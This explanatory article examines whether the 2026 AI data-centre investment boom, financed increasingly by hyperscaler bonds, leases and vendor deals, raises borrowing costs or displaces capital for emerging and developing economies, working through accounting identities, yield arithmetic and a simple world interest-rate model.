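# Does the AI investment boom draw capital away from emerging markets?

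## What are international capital flows, and what moves them?

The AI investment boom is the rush by technology companies to build data centres, which house the computers that run artificial intelligence. The companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in rich countries, and borrowing a growing share of it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) groups all countries outside its list of advanced economies, from China and Brazil to the poorest, as emerging market and developing economies ("developing countries" for short). Governments and firms in these countries raise funds in the same world markets as the technology companies, so the boom could leave less for them. Economists say one borrower crowds out others when its demand makes funds more expensive or scarcer for them.

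This is hard to test because a war in the Middle East, oil prices and government deficits pushed up interest rates in the same months of 2026. The kind of money matters too, since some kinds move much more easily than others.

### Kinds of flow

A capital flow is a purchase or sale of assets across a border. A technology company that builds a data centre in Malaysia makes a foreign direct investment (FDI), an investment that brings lasting control or influence over a business. Economists call FDI "greenfield" when the investor builds something new instead of buying an existing business. A Canadian pension fund that buys a Brazilian government bond makes a portfolio investment, a purchase of bonds (portfolio debt) or shares (portfolio equity) without control of the issuer. A Japanese bank that lends to an Indonesian power company makes a cross-border bank loan. Central banks also move capital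 when they buy or sell their reserves of foreign currency.

The pension fund can sell its bond in minutes. The bank usually has to wait for its loan to fall due, and the owner of a half-built data centre may wait years for a buyer.

### Saving, investment and the current account

A country's households and government spend part of the national income on consumption, and economists call the rest saving. The country also invests, in the sense of putting up buildings and installing machines. If it invests more than it saves, it is spending more than its income, and the extra goods have to come from abroad. The current account records that balance: exports minus imports, plus net income and transfers from other countries. The IMF's *Selected Issues in Integrated Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Analysis*, a chapter drafted for the manual that statisticians follow, derives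 the link in a few steps, which in simplified form run:

- income = consumption + investment + current account
- saving = income − consumption
- therefore current account = saving − investment

A country in deficit pays for the difference by selling foreign assets or taking on new liabilities to foreigners, while a country in surplus builds up claims on the rest of the world. Apart from a small item for things like debt forgiveness, the current account therefore also equals the net outflow of capital.

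Suppose a country with an income of 100 consumes 78, saves 22 and invests 22. Its current account is zero. Its companies then start building data centres, and investment rises to 26 while saving stays at 22. The current account falls to 22 − 26 = −4. The country now imports 4 more than it exports, say because it buys foreign chips, and foreigners gain 4 more in claims on it, perhaps 3 in company bonds and 1 in shares.

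A deficit in one country means an equal surplus in the rest of the world, so the rest of the world's balance has to rise by 4. Suppose the rest of the world initially saves 50 and invests 50.

| | Before the boom | Boom, saving elsewhere unchanged | Boom, saving elsewhere rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom country: saving | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Boom country: investment | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| Boom country: current account | 0 | −4 | −4 |
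| Rest of world: saving | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| Rest of world: investment | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Rest of world: current account | 0 | +4 | +4 |

If saving elsewhere stays at 50, the boom displaces investment in other countries one for one. If it rises to 54, the boom displaces none. Real cases presumably fall in between, but the arithmetic can't show where, and the IMF's chapter warns against inferring causation from an accounting identity. The arithmetic also can't show which countries would invest less, and these could include Germany and Japan as well as Kenya. The boom country might also build fewer houses and offices or save more, which would shrink its deficit or prevent it.

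### Gross and net flows

The current account captures only net flows, the difference between foreigners' purchases of a country's assets and residents' purchases of foreign assets. Gross flows count the two sides separately, though even a gross inflow is foreigners' purchases of the country's assets minus their sales. In an example from the IMF, a company that sells bonds abroad and puts the proceeds in short-term foreign assets creates an inflow and an outflow of the same size, so the net flow is zero.

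A steady current account is weak evidence that the AI boom has had no effect on an emerging market. Suppose a European insurer sells $3 billion of South African government bonds to buy the bonds of an American technology company, and South African pension funds buy the government bonds with $3 billion they bring home from overseas. South Africa saves and invests as much as before, and its current account does not change. But the pension funds may have bought the bonds only at a lower price, in which case the government will pay a higher interest rate on its next bond.

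The economist Claudio Borio made a related point in *On the centrality of the current account in international economics*, a 2015 speech for the Bank for International Settlements. He argued that economists give the current account too much weight because they fail to separate saving from financing. Saving is income that is not consumed. Financing is obtaining the means to pay, which a company can do by borrowing deposits that a bank has just created. Much of the literature still relies on decades-old models of net flows, according to *How does international capital flow?* (2021), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground.

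### What a government pays to borrow

A bond's yield is the annual return that a buyer earns at the price paid, and for a new bond it is what the borrower pays. Investors usually price a developing country's dollar bonds against US Treasury bonds, the American government's own debt:

dollar yield = yield on a US Treasury bond of the same maturity + sovereign spread

A government's sovereign spread is the extra yield investors demand for lending to it instead of to the US government. Kenya sold a $1.5 billion bond maturing in 2031 at a yield of 10.375% in February 2024, according to the World Bank's *International Debt Report 2025* (2025). US Treasuries of the same maturity then yielded a little over 4%, so Kenya's spread was about 6 percentage points, or 600 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

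An investment boom could raise either part of a country's dollar borrowing cost, the Treasury yield or the spread above it. Heavy demand for funds in the United States could lift the Treasury yield, which underlies the cost of all borrowing in dollars. That yield combines the short-term interest rates investors expect over the life of the bond with a term premium, the extra return they want for holding one long bond instead of rolling over short ones. Competition from technology companies' bonds could widen the spread, but so could investors generally becoming less willing to take risks, or bad news from the country itself.

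The Treasury yield and the spread can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a government's spread narrows from 3 percentage points to 2.5 while the Treasury yield rises from 4% to 4.8%. The government now pays 7.3% instead of 7%, but someone who watches only spreads would conclude that borrowing had become easier.

The formula applies only to dollar bonds. Yields on bonds in a country's own currency depend more on domestic inflation and central bank policy, and many governments have been relying on that market. In 50 of the 86 countries with World Bank data, domestic government debt grew faster than external debt between 2023 and 2024.

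### Push and pull

Economists divide the causes of capital flows into push factors, which lie outside the receiving country, and pull factors, which lie inside it. For Kenya, US interest rates are a push factor, while its own growth and public debt are pull factors. *What Drives Capital Flows to Emerging Markets?* (Koepke, 2019) reviewed the empirical literature and found that global risk aversion and foreign interest rates matter most for portfolio flows and somewhat less for bank lending. An earlier version (Koepke, 2015) found that foreign direct investment responds least to push factors and that pull factors matter for every type of flow.

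The relative importance of push and pull factors changes over time. *Capital Flows* (Fratzscher, 2011) tracked portfolio flows to 50 economies through the 2008 financial crisis and found that push factors drove them during the crisis, while conditions in individual countries explained more in 2009 and 2010, especially in emerging markets.

It is less clear how far good policy at home protects a country from push factors. Research summarised in the World Economic Forum's *How do push factors affect capital flows to emerging markets?* (2015) found that sounder institutions and stronger growth did not insulate countries from waves of capital. The IMF's *Capital Flows to Emerging Markets* (2026) found that market scares hit flows harder in countries with weaker institutions, thinner reserves or higher public debt. Both findings can be true, since a country's flows can rise and fall with its neighbours'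 while it loses less money. The older study also measured how far flows moved together, while the IMF measured how they responded to a gauge of market fear.

For most developing countries, the AI boom is a push factor. For a country that makes computer parts or mines copper, it is also partly a pull factor, because it improves prospects at home. If Koepke's ranking holds, pressure from American interest rates should affect bond and share purchases well before it affects FDI. A fall in FDI alone would need another explanation, such as companies choosing to build in Texas instead of Thailand.

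### Who lends to developing countries

After 2008 international banks cut back, new regulation made risk-taking more expensive for them, and borrowers in emerging markets turned to bond investors. Foreign-held portfolio debt averages about 15% of GDP in emerging markets, up from around 9% in 2006, according to *As Emerging Markets Attract More Nonbank Capital, They Also Face New Challenges* (Fendoglu, Qureshi and Suntheim, 2026). Nonbank investors (funds, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds) supply 80% of this debt, which excludes FDI and bank loans. Their share is twice what it was twenty years ago. Levels of portfolio debt vary widely, and in the IMF chapter on which the article draws, they exceed 20% of GDP in one emerging market out of five. Foreign holdings of shares average about 7% of GDP.

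Nonbank investors as a group react more sharply than banks to market scares. Many of them also buy American corporate bonds, so a data centre project in Virginia can compete with a finance ministry in Africa for the same money.

That competition most directly affects the larger emerging markets, such as Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia, whose bonds and shares foreigners trade every day. Frontier markets are poorer, their financial markets are small and thinly traded, and their access to foreign lenders is unreliable. The World Bank (2026) counts 56 of them, and *Frontier markets fall short of promise as investment stalls, World Bank says* (Nuttall, 2026) describes their access to international finance as "limited but meaningful". Investment per person in these economies has grown less than half as fast in the 2020s as in the 2010s. This slowdown can't simply be attributed to AI, because the 2020s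 average includes the pandemic and the years before data-centre spending took off.

Low-income countries borrow mainly from official lenders, which are other governments and institutions such as the World Bank and the IMF, often at below-market interest rates. Among countries that qualify for low-interest loans from the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for poorer members, official lenders held 63% of long-term external debt at the end of 2024 and bondholders only 9%. A rise in the cost of market finance therefore affects a fairly small part of what these countries owe. But they pay high rates when they do sell bonds. The World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026) reported that IDA-eligible countries paid an average of 9.4% on new bonds in 2025, against 5.5% for better-off developing countries. The groups overlap,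 and Kenya belongs to two of them because it qualifies for IDA credit and also sells bonds to foreign investors.

### Price, quantity and composition

People who say that the AI boom draws capital away from developing countries may mean that it raises the price of capital, reduces the quantity, or changes the kind of capital and where it goes. Each of these can be true without the others.

Any effect on price would show up in yields. The claim would gain support if developing countries' yields rose when technology companies sold large amounts of bonds or announced bigger spending plans, and if the rise remained after accounting for war, oil and deficits. It would also help to know which part of the yield had moved. A general increase in yields over the same year proves little, because too much else was happening.

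Quantity means how much foreigners buy and lend, and ultimately how much the receiving countries invest. Lending can fall because lenders withdraw or because borrowers want less. Yields help to distinguish the two, since they should rise in the first case and fall in the second. This test is less reliable when a government has a bond falling due, because it has to refinance at almost any price, so its borrowing may not fall even if lenders pull back. Kenya, for example, issued a bond in 2024 with a 9.75% coupon to pay off part of an older one with a 6.875% coupon.

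Foreign lending to developing countries did not dry up in 2025, a year of heavy AI spending, according to World Bank figures. Public borrowers in these countries sold $251 billion of bonds, nearly 35% more than the year before. After debt service, long-term lending swung from a net outflow of $118 billion to a net inflow of $45 billion. The better-off borrowers paid slightly less on new bonds than in 2024, while IDA-eligible countries paid private lenders 8.2% on new debt of all kinds, the highest rate since 1989. These averages depend on which countries borrowed, and what volumes and rates would have been without the boom can't be inferred from these figures.

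By the following spring, money was leaving several emerging markets. Fendoglu and colleagues linked those outflows to the war in the Middle East, so their timing alone cannot show that the AI investment boom caused them.

Claims about the composition of capital flows need more detailed data on FDI projects by country and industry, the maturity of new debt, and how flows are split between the few countries that supply the boom and the many that do not. *IMF flags rising global financial stability risks* (Asoodani, 2026) reported that the IMF saw a "K-shaped" pattern in April 2026, with investors favouring short-term debt and carry trades (borrowing in a low-interest currency to hold assets in a high-interest one) over the more stable FDI. A country could take in as many dollars as before and still be worse off if hedge funds' purchases of three-month bills had replaced investment in a car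 plant.

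## How large is the AI buildout, and how is it financed?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex), meaning long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and both figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally on a technology blog. Analysts call these four companies hyperscalers because of the scale of their computing, and usually count Oracle as one too.

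The four companies' own forecasts for all of 2026 total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so money is not the only limit on the pace of building.

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery.

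### Who is counted

Estimates for 2026 differ mainly because they cover different companies. The research firm TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to Fitzgerald's four and gets $957 billion, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is 106% more than the nine spent in 2025. The investment bank Goldman Sachs tried to isolate spending on AI, whoever does it. Its model gives about $765 billion for 2026 and $1.6 trillion for 2031, according to Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*

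Forecasts have tended to go out of date within months. In March the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, projected that nine hyperscalers would spend $4.1 trillion on capex from 2026 to 2030, an average of $820 billion a year (OECD, 2026). TrendForce now expects its nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027 alone, which would bring their total for 2026 and 2027 to about $2.5 trillion. The two lists of companies may differ, but the OECD's projection looks low.

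### Against the world economy

US GDP is about $32 trillion and world GDP about $125 trillion. The world invests roughly a quarter of its GDP, so world investment is about as large as US GDP.

| | Rough size | Four US companies ($730bn) | Nine US and Chinese companies ($957bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | $32tn | 2.3% | – |
| World GDP | $125tn | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| World investment | $32tn | 2.3% | 3.0% |

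The companies also build abroad, so comparing their spending with US GDP gives only a rough sense of its scale. Adrian and Gourinchas (2026) report in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* that investment in information technology is at its highest share of US output since 2001. The four companies' combined capex budget for 2026 equals about a quarter of what all US nonfinancial companies spent on capex in 2025, which the OECD's comparison implies was about $3 trillion.

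The AI buildout is only two or three percent of world investment, but other borrowers have to adjust to the increase, which came very quickly. TrendForce's figures imply that the nine companies it covers are spending about $490 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If world investment grows by 5% in a normal year, that increase equals nearly a third of the roughly $1.6 trillion added. Unless world saving has risen to match, an increase this large could plausibly affect other borrowers.

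### Capex paid out of profits

The hyperscalers paid for most of the early buildout from their own earnings, without having to raise money from investors. This spending could still leave less money for other borrowers, because the cash would otherwise have gone somewhere else.

Suppose a company makes a profit of $100, and its shareholders spend $20 of every $100 they receive and reinvest the other $80.

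- If the company builds nothing and pays out the profit, the shareholders put $80 into other companies' shares, government bonds or bank deposits.
- If it spends the profit on a data centre, the $80 never reaches those markets.
- If it pays out the profit and borrows $100 for the data centre, the shareholders still reinvest $80 but the lenders hand over $100. Other borrowers have $100 less than if the company had built nothing.

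Building a data centre from profits therefore takes $80 from other borrowers, while building it on credit takes $100. The $20 difference is what shareholders would have spent rather than saved if the company had paid out the profits. It shrinks if they spend more anyway because the data centre has raised the share price. The example ignores the saving of chip makers and builders, who receive the $100 in both cases and put some of it back into the markets. The result is similar if the company would otherwise have kept the cash, because large companies hold much of their spare money in government and corporate bonds. When a company stops buying bonds, other investors have to buy more of them.

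The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is the cash left from operations after capex, fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. The companies therefore had $147 billion less for dividends, share buybacks, debt repayment and purchases of securities, which is more than the hyperscalers raised from bond markets in all of 2025.

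On this measure, operations still covered the four companies' capex over the year as a whole, but in the third quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Part of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall came from a European Commission fine and a build-up of inventory, which may not recur. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond portfolios at the fund company Invesco, which may own some of the companies' debt.

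Companies may absorb similar amounts of saving whether they fund investment from retained profits or by issuing bonds, but the two affect different investors first. When a company cancels a buyback, its shareholders have less cash to reinvest, and they might have put that money almost anywhere. When Meta issues a bond, it has to sell it to bond investors, whom the Indonesian government also needs to buy its debt. The shift from profits to borrowing therefore matters for developing countries even if total capital spending stays the same.

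### Bonds

The borrowing rose sharply in 2025. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) put the hyperscalers' 2025 bond sales at more than $100 billion. The OECD counted $122 billion for its nine companies, nearly half of all the money technology companies raised from bond markets worldwide. Eufinger and Sakasai, writing for the business school IESE, found that the 2025 total was more than three times the average of the previous five years.

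In 2026 the pace roughly doubled. By late November, Brill reported, the year's sales had reached:

- $63 billion at Amazon, plus about $36 billion in currencies other than the dollar
- $45 billion at Alphabet, plus about $35 billion in other currencies
- $25 billion at Meta
- $25 billion at Oracle

Microsoft sold no bonds. The four borrowers raised about $229 billion in total, close to the $251 billion that all public borrowers in developing countries raised from bonds in 2025.

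Totals are much higher when they include more borrowers and more kinds of debt. Hyperscalers and data-centre developers together sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October 2026, more than six times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A later article on the site, *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026), put all AI-related debt issued that year, including loans and private debt, at $599 billion by 29 November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026).

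The Federal Reserve's total is higher even though it ends a month earlier and excludes one large class of private placements. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes the gap to different definitions and coverage. Goldman Sachs expects AI-related borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026).

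AI companies' share of the bond market depends on which bonds are counted. The Federal Reserve found that advanced computing's share of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, sold by companies outside finance rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. According to the article on global bond sales, hyperscalers and data-centre developers accounted for less than 6% of the $6.61 trillion that companies, banks and governments had raised by late October, but about a third of the increase over the previous year, twice as much as governments. The $6.61 trillion looks too small to include ordinary government bond auctions, since the US Treasury alone sells trillions of dollars of debt a year, so the comparison with governments probably overstates the AI companies' importance.

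The Federal Reserve estimates that about $1.1 trillion of publicly sold debt tied to advanced computing is outstanding, equal to only about 3% of the $36.4 trillion of corporate bonds that the OECD counted worldwide at the end of 2025. But AI debt's share of new bonds from American investment-grade companies outside finance has risen from 6% to 31% in three years. Although investors can buy the new bonds with interest payments, money from maturing bonds and fresh savings, a rise this fast gives them less time to do so.

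So far the borrowers look able to repay. Brill calculates that since the end of 2024 the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion and their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion. That measure of earnings leaves out depreciation, which is a large cost in this business. Alphabet says that servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure and generally last six years. A company that buys them with a ten-year bond will have to replace them before it has repaid the bond.

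### Leases and separate vehicles

A hyperscaler can also get a data centre without borrowing the money itself. The BIS describes a common arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. A group of investors sets up a separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle, to own the data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.
2. The hyperscaler signs a long lease on the building, or promises to buy a fixed amount of its computing capacity, and may guarantee part of the vehicle's value.
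3. The vehicle borrows against those promises, mostly from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on the open market, and from insurers and other institutions.
4. The hyperscaler's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.

The hyperscaler records rental payments over many years, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". Meta, for example, has a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its share comes to about $8 billion, and others must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Most of that $33 billion would not appear in Meta's capex, so the totals at the start of this section understate global spending on AI data centres.

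The Federal Reserve found that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract obliges a company to pay for power or computing even if it doesn't use it. The same companies had a little over $800 billion of ordinary debt. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion.

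The $3 trillion of commitments overstates how much money the buildout has taken from the world's savers. The figures are undiscounted sums of payments over many years, and the Federal Reserve warns against comparing them directly with debt. Many of the payments will come out of future revenue. Some of the leases also back loans that financing vehicles have already taken out, so adding the leases to those loans would count the same building twice. The money that vehicles and developers are raising now does compete with other borrowers, but nobody has a good figure for it because much of it is private.

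### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies have also been investing in their own customers. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in a developer of AI models, which then orders $10 billion of chips. The order supports the chip maker's revenue forecast and share price, which helps it make the next investment. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the IMF, reviews 14 such deals made since 2023. It finds about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

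Suppliers can help a customer borrow without lending it money. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains that makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, sometimes guarantee the chips' future resale value. Suppose a small cloud company borrows against $10 billion of GPUs, and the maker guarantees that they will sell for at least $4 billion in three years. If the cloud company fails and the chips sell for $2.5 billion, the maker owes the lender $1.5 billion. The lender can therefore treat a weak borrower almost like a strong one, up to the guaranteed amount.

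Most worries about these deals concern what happens if demand for AI disappoints. One failure could then cut the revenue, share prices and collateral of several companies at once. The IMF judged in April 2026 that the effect on financial stability was still modest.

These deals compete with developing countries for capital mainly when they borrow from lenders other than the AI companies themselves. When a chip maker buys a stake in a customer that spends the money on its chips, the money returns to the chip maker, and outside investors have supplied little beyond the profits it kept. But banks, funds and insurers that lend to these deals might otherwise have lent the money elsewhere. The IMF's $650 billion total does not separate their lending from AI companies' loans to one another, so it is an upper limit on what the 14 deals borrowed from outside lenders.

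### Which investors could hold either

A data centre competes with a developing country for an investor's money only if that investor is willing and allowed to buy both kinds of debt. Maturity is not an obstacle, since most of the hyperscalers' 2025 bonds run for more than five years and Kenya's 2024 dollar bond runs for seven. Brill notes that long bonds were fairly scarce at the beginning of 2026, until technology companies and firms financing takeovers began to sell large amounts of them. Life insurers and pension funds want long bonds to match their promises to customers, and they are also natural buyers of 30-year debt from governments such as Mexico's.

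Credit quality divides the market much more sharply. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no debt rated below investment grade. Mexico, Indonesia and the big hyperscalers have had investment-grade ratings for years, while Kenya and most other frontier markets are rated well below that.

| Investor | Could buy from the AI buildout | Could buy from developing countries |
|---|---|---|
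| Life insurer or pension fund limited to investment grade | Bonds of Alphabet or Amazon | Dollar bonds of Mexico or Indonesia |
| Fund that buys riskier, high-yield debt | Bonds of small cloud companies and data-centre developers | Dollar bonds of Kenya, if its rules allow |
| Private credit fund | Loans to data-centre vehicles | Mostly loans to companies |
| Fund limited to emerging market bonds | Almost nothing | Nearly all traded government bonds |
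| Official lender such as the World Bank | Nothing | Low-interest loans to poorer countries |

In October 2026 The Straits Times reported that Meta had to offer yields of more than 7%, and riskier cloud companies more than 9%. In 2025, yields on new bonds averaged 5.5% for better-off developing countries and 9.4% for IDA-eligible ones. These figures don't show that Meta is a worse risk than Brazil, because they come from different years and the yield on ten-year US Treasuries had risen above 5.3% by October 2026. But investors who want 9% and can accept some risk of default now have a large new supply of bonds from American companies to choose from.

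The hyperscalers sell mainly investment-grade debt, so they probably compete mostly with emerging markets that have investment-grade ratings. Frontier markets compete mainly with the riskier part of the buildout, which is smaller but whose buyers include high-yield funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles. Specialised emerging market funds have rules that stop them from switching to hyperscaler debt, but their clients can switch. If a pension scheme moves 1% of its assets from such a fund into American corporate bonds, the fund has to sell holdings, regardless of its manager's view of Kenya or Indonesia.

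## How could an investment boom in one country make capital dearer in another?

The AI boom can raise Mexico's borrowing costs directly when an insurer buys a Meta bond instead of a Mexican one. It could also raise costs for borrowers that never compete with Meta for a lender, because interest rates around the world tend to move together. In a 2015 Bank of England paper, *Secular drivers of the global real interest rate*, Rachel and Smith found that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) rates had fallen by about 4.5 percentage points since the 1980s. Rates in emerging markets followed a similar path over the roughly ten years for which there are data. Rachel and Smith attribute most of the fall to changes in how much the world wants to save and invest, and an investment boom should raise rates through the same mechanism.

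New investment uses up resources. Connolly (2026) gives the example of a person who decides to make a ladder and has to consume less or drop some other project to find the time. In a world economy, a higher interest rate leads people to do one or the other.

### Two regions and one interest rate

Divide the world into a boom region and everyone else, and let investors lend freely between the two. At higher real interest rates households want to save more, because saving pays better, and companies want to invest less, because fewer projects cover the cost of borrowing. The boom then spreads as follows:

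1. Before the boom, the world wants to save exactly as much as it wants to invest at a real interest rate of, say, 2%.
2. Companies in the boom region find new projects and want to invest more at 2%. Nobody wants to save more at that rate, so there is not enough money for everyone.
3. The companies offer lenders a higher return. Investors elsewhere sell other bonds to lend to them, and yields on those bonds rise until investors no longer gain by switching.
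4. At the higher rate households in both regions save a little more, and companies in both regions cancel their least profitable projects. The rate stops rising when the additional saving and the cancelled projects together match the boom's extra demand.
5. The rest of the world now saves more than it invests and lends the difference to the boom region, which runs a current account deficit.

The size of the increase is then:

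rate rise = extra investment demand / (response of saving + response of investment)

How much the world interest rate rises depends on how far saving rises and investment falls, as a percentage of GDP, for each percentage point increase in the rate. For example, if these responses add up to 2% of GDP per point, extra demand for capital equal to 0.4% of world GDP would raise the rate by 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 percentage points. That demand would be about $500 billion, roughly how much more the nine companies that TrendForce covers are spending in 2026 than in 2025.

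| Combined response (% of GDP per point) | Rate rise (points) | Extra interest for a country with external debt of 60% of GDP (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (half) | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 4 (double) | 0.1 | 0.06 |

How much investment the boom displaces depends on how the response divides between saving and investment. Suppose saving accounts for 0.8 of the 2 and investment for 1.2, and all countries respond alike. A developing country with a GDP of $100 billion then saves $160 million more, invests $240 million less, and lends the combined $400 million abroad. Worldwide, every $100 of new data centres is matched by $40 of extra saving and a $60 fall in other investment. Some of that fall is in the boom region itself, mostly in things like housing. Developing countries produce roughly 40% of world GDP, so their investment falls by about $24.

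If saving did not respond to interest rates at all, the whole $100 would come out of other investment, and this possibility is hard to rule out. Rachel and Smith found that saving and investment hardly changed as shares of world GDP while interest rates fell by 4.5 percentage points, which could mean that one of the two is insensitive to rates. They chose to assume that both respond and that other forces had offset each other. Their estimate of how strongly saving responds is an average of ten studies published between 1967 and 1983, whose estimates run from zero to 1.8.

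In their calibration, an increase in desired saving of 4% of GDP lowers the interest rate by about 0.9 points, so the combined response of saving and investment is about 4.4% of GDP per point. A later paper by Lukasz Rachel and Larry Summers implies a similar response. According to Retirement Income Journal's *Rates would be negative without government debt and deficits*, they estimated that saving in the OECD countries would have exceeded investment by 9 to 14% of GDP if real rates had not fallen. Rates fell by about 3 points, so the combined response was between 3 and 5% of GDP per point. On these estimates, extra demand of 0.4% of world GDP raises the interest rate by only about 0.1 points.

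These are long-run responses, though. Within a year or two, few companies will abandon a half-built factory and few households will change how much they save, so rates probably rise more at first. The extra demand may also last and grow. If all of the nine companies' $957 billion for 2026 were extra demand, which is certainly an overestimate, the rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points with the long-run response and 0.4 with a response of 2.

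### How much of the demand is extra?

The formula uses the increase in the world's total demand for investment, and a boom in data centres can coincide with a slump in other investment, as it has in the United States. Private investment there has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and some other construction have shrunk while spending on computers has jumped, according to Horwich (2026), *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

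The boom may so far have put little net pressure on interest rates. But some of the fall in housebuilding could be the displacement that the model predicts, happening inside the boom region before it reaches other regions. Housing is weak partly because interest rates are high, which is partly because the Federal Reserve is fighting inflation. Data centres also compete with builders for materials and perhaps for funds.

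Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy*. They compared 32 economies, found that total investment was higher relative to GDP in those best prepared for AI, and inferred that business investment had not grown at the expense of housing or public works. The comparison cannot settle the matter. Well-prepared countries may also have invested more before the boom. And if capital moves freely, any investment the boom displaced would be spread across all countries, including the badly prepared ones in the comparison group.

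The burden of higher interest rates also depends on which borrowers cut back. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* notes that AI companies seemed relatively immune to higher rates in the past, though that may be changing as some technology borrowers have to pay a noticeable risk premium. As long as AI companies expect very high returns, an extra half point of interest will not stop them from investing, so house buyers, small firms and governments have to cut back more.

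### What 0.2 points would cost a debtor

A country with external debt of 60% of GDP that pays 0.2 percentage points more on all of it pays an extra 0.12% of GDP a year in interest, or $120 million for an economy of $100 billion. The cost rises slowly, because fixed-rate bonds keep their rates until they are refinanced. If a tenth of the debt falls due each year, the extra cost is 0.012% of GDP in the first year and takes ten years to reach the full amount. Rates on floating-rate loans adjust within months.

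Poorer countries would lose less, because they owe most of their debt to official lenders, often on fixed and favourable terms. IDA-eligible countries owe 37% of their debt to other lenders, and if only that part became more expensive, the cost would be about 0.04% of GDP. A country with large reserves of US Treasury bonds would also earn a little more on them.

An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points is small next to recent changes in borrowing costs. The coupon on the bond Kenya sold in 2024 was almost 3 points higher than on the one it partly replaced. Even if the effect were real, it would be hard to see in any single country's yields. The lost investment would be larger, at 0.24% of GDP a year in the example, but also harder to see.

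### Higher expected growth

Interest rates could rise even if nobody built anything, simply because people expected AI to make them richer. Households that expect a higher income want to spend some of it now, so they save less or borrow more. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + g / τ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience (the rate at which they discount the future), g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and τ is how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1%, g is 1.5% and τ is 1, the interest rate is 2.5%. If expected growth rises to 2%, the interest rate rises to 3%. With a τ of 0.5, the same rise in expected growth would raise the interest rate by one percentage point.

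Rachel and Smith allowed for a rise in interest rates of one to two percentage points for each point of productivity growth. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the median estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth is about half a point a year. Together, these suggest that interest rates would rise by 0.5 to 1 point if the whole world expected to grow that much faster, several times the effect of the AI build-out itself. If only a region with a quarter of world GDP expected the faster growth, the effect would be perhaps a quarter as large.

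A higher world interest rate hurts a country that does not share in the growth. Silicon Continent's *r without g* argues that Europe would pay the higher rate without getting the faster growth that offsets it elsewhere. The argument applies at least as well to a poor country with little computing capacity. If public debt is 60% of GDP and the interest rate rises by half a point with no change in growth, the government's annual budget balance before interest payments has to be 0.3% of GDP higher to keep the debt from growing faster than the economy.

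The Ramsey rule may not describe how people actually behave. Horwich quotes two Minneapolis Fed economists, Cristina Arellano and Alisdair McKay, who doubt that many households connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. Arellano adds that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, and that the interest rate depends on consumption growth. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, distinguishes a one-time increase in what the economy can produce from a lasting rise in its growth rate. Under the Ramsey rule, only the lasting rise keeps the interest rate up, because growth returns to its old pace after a one-time increase.

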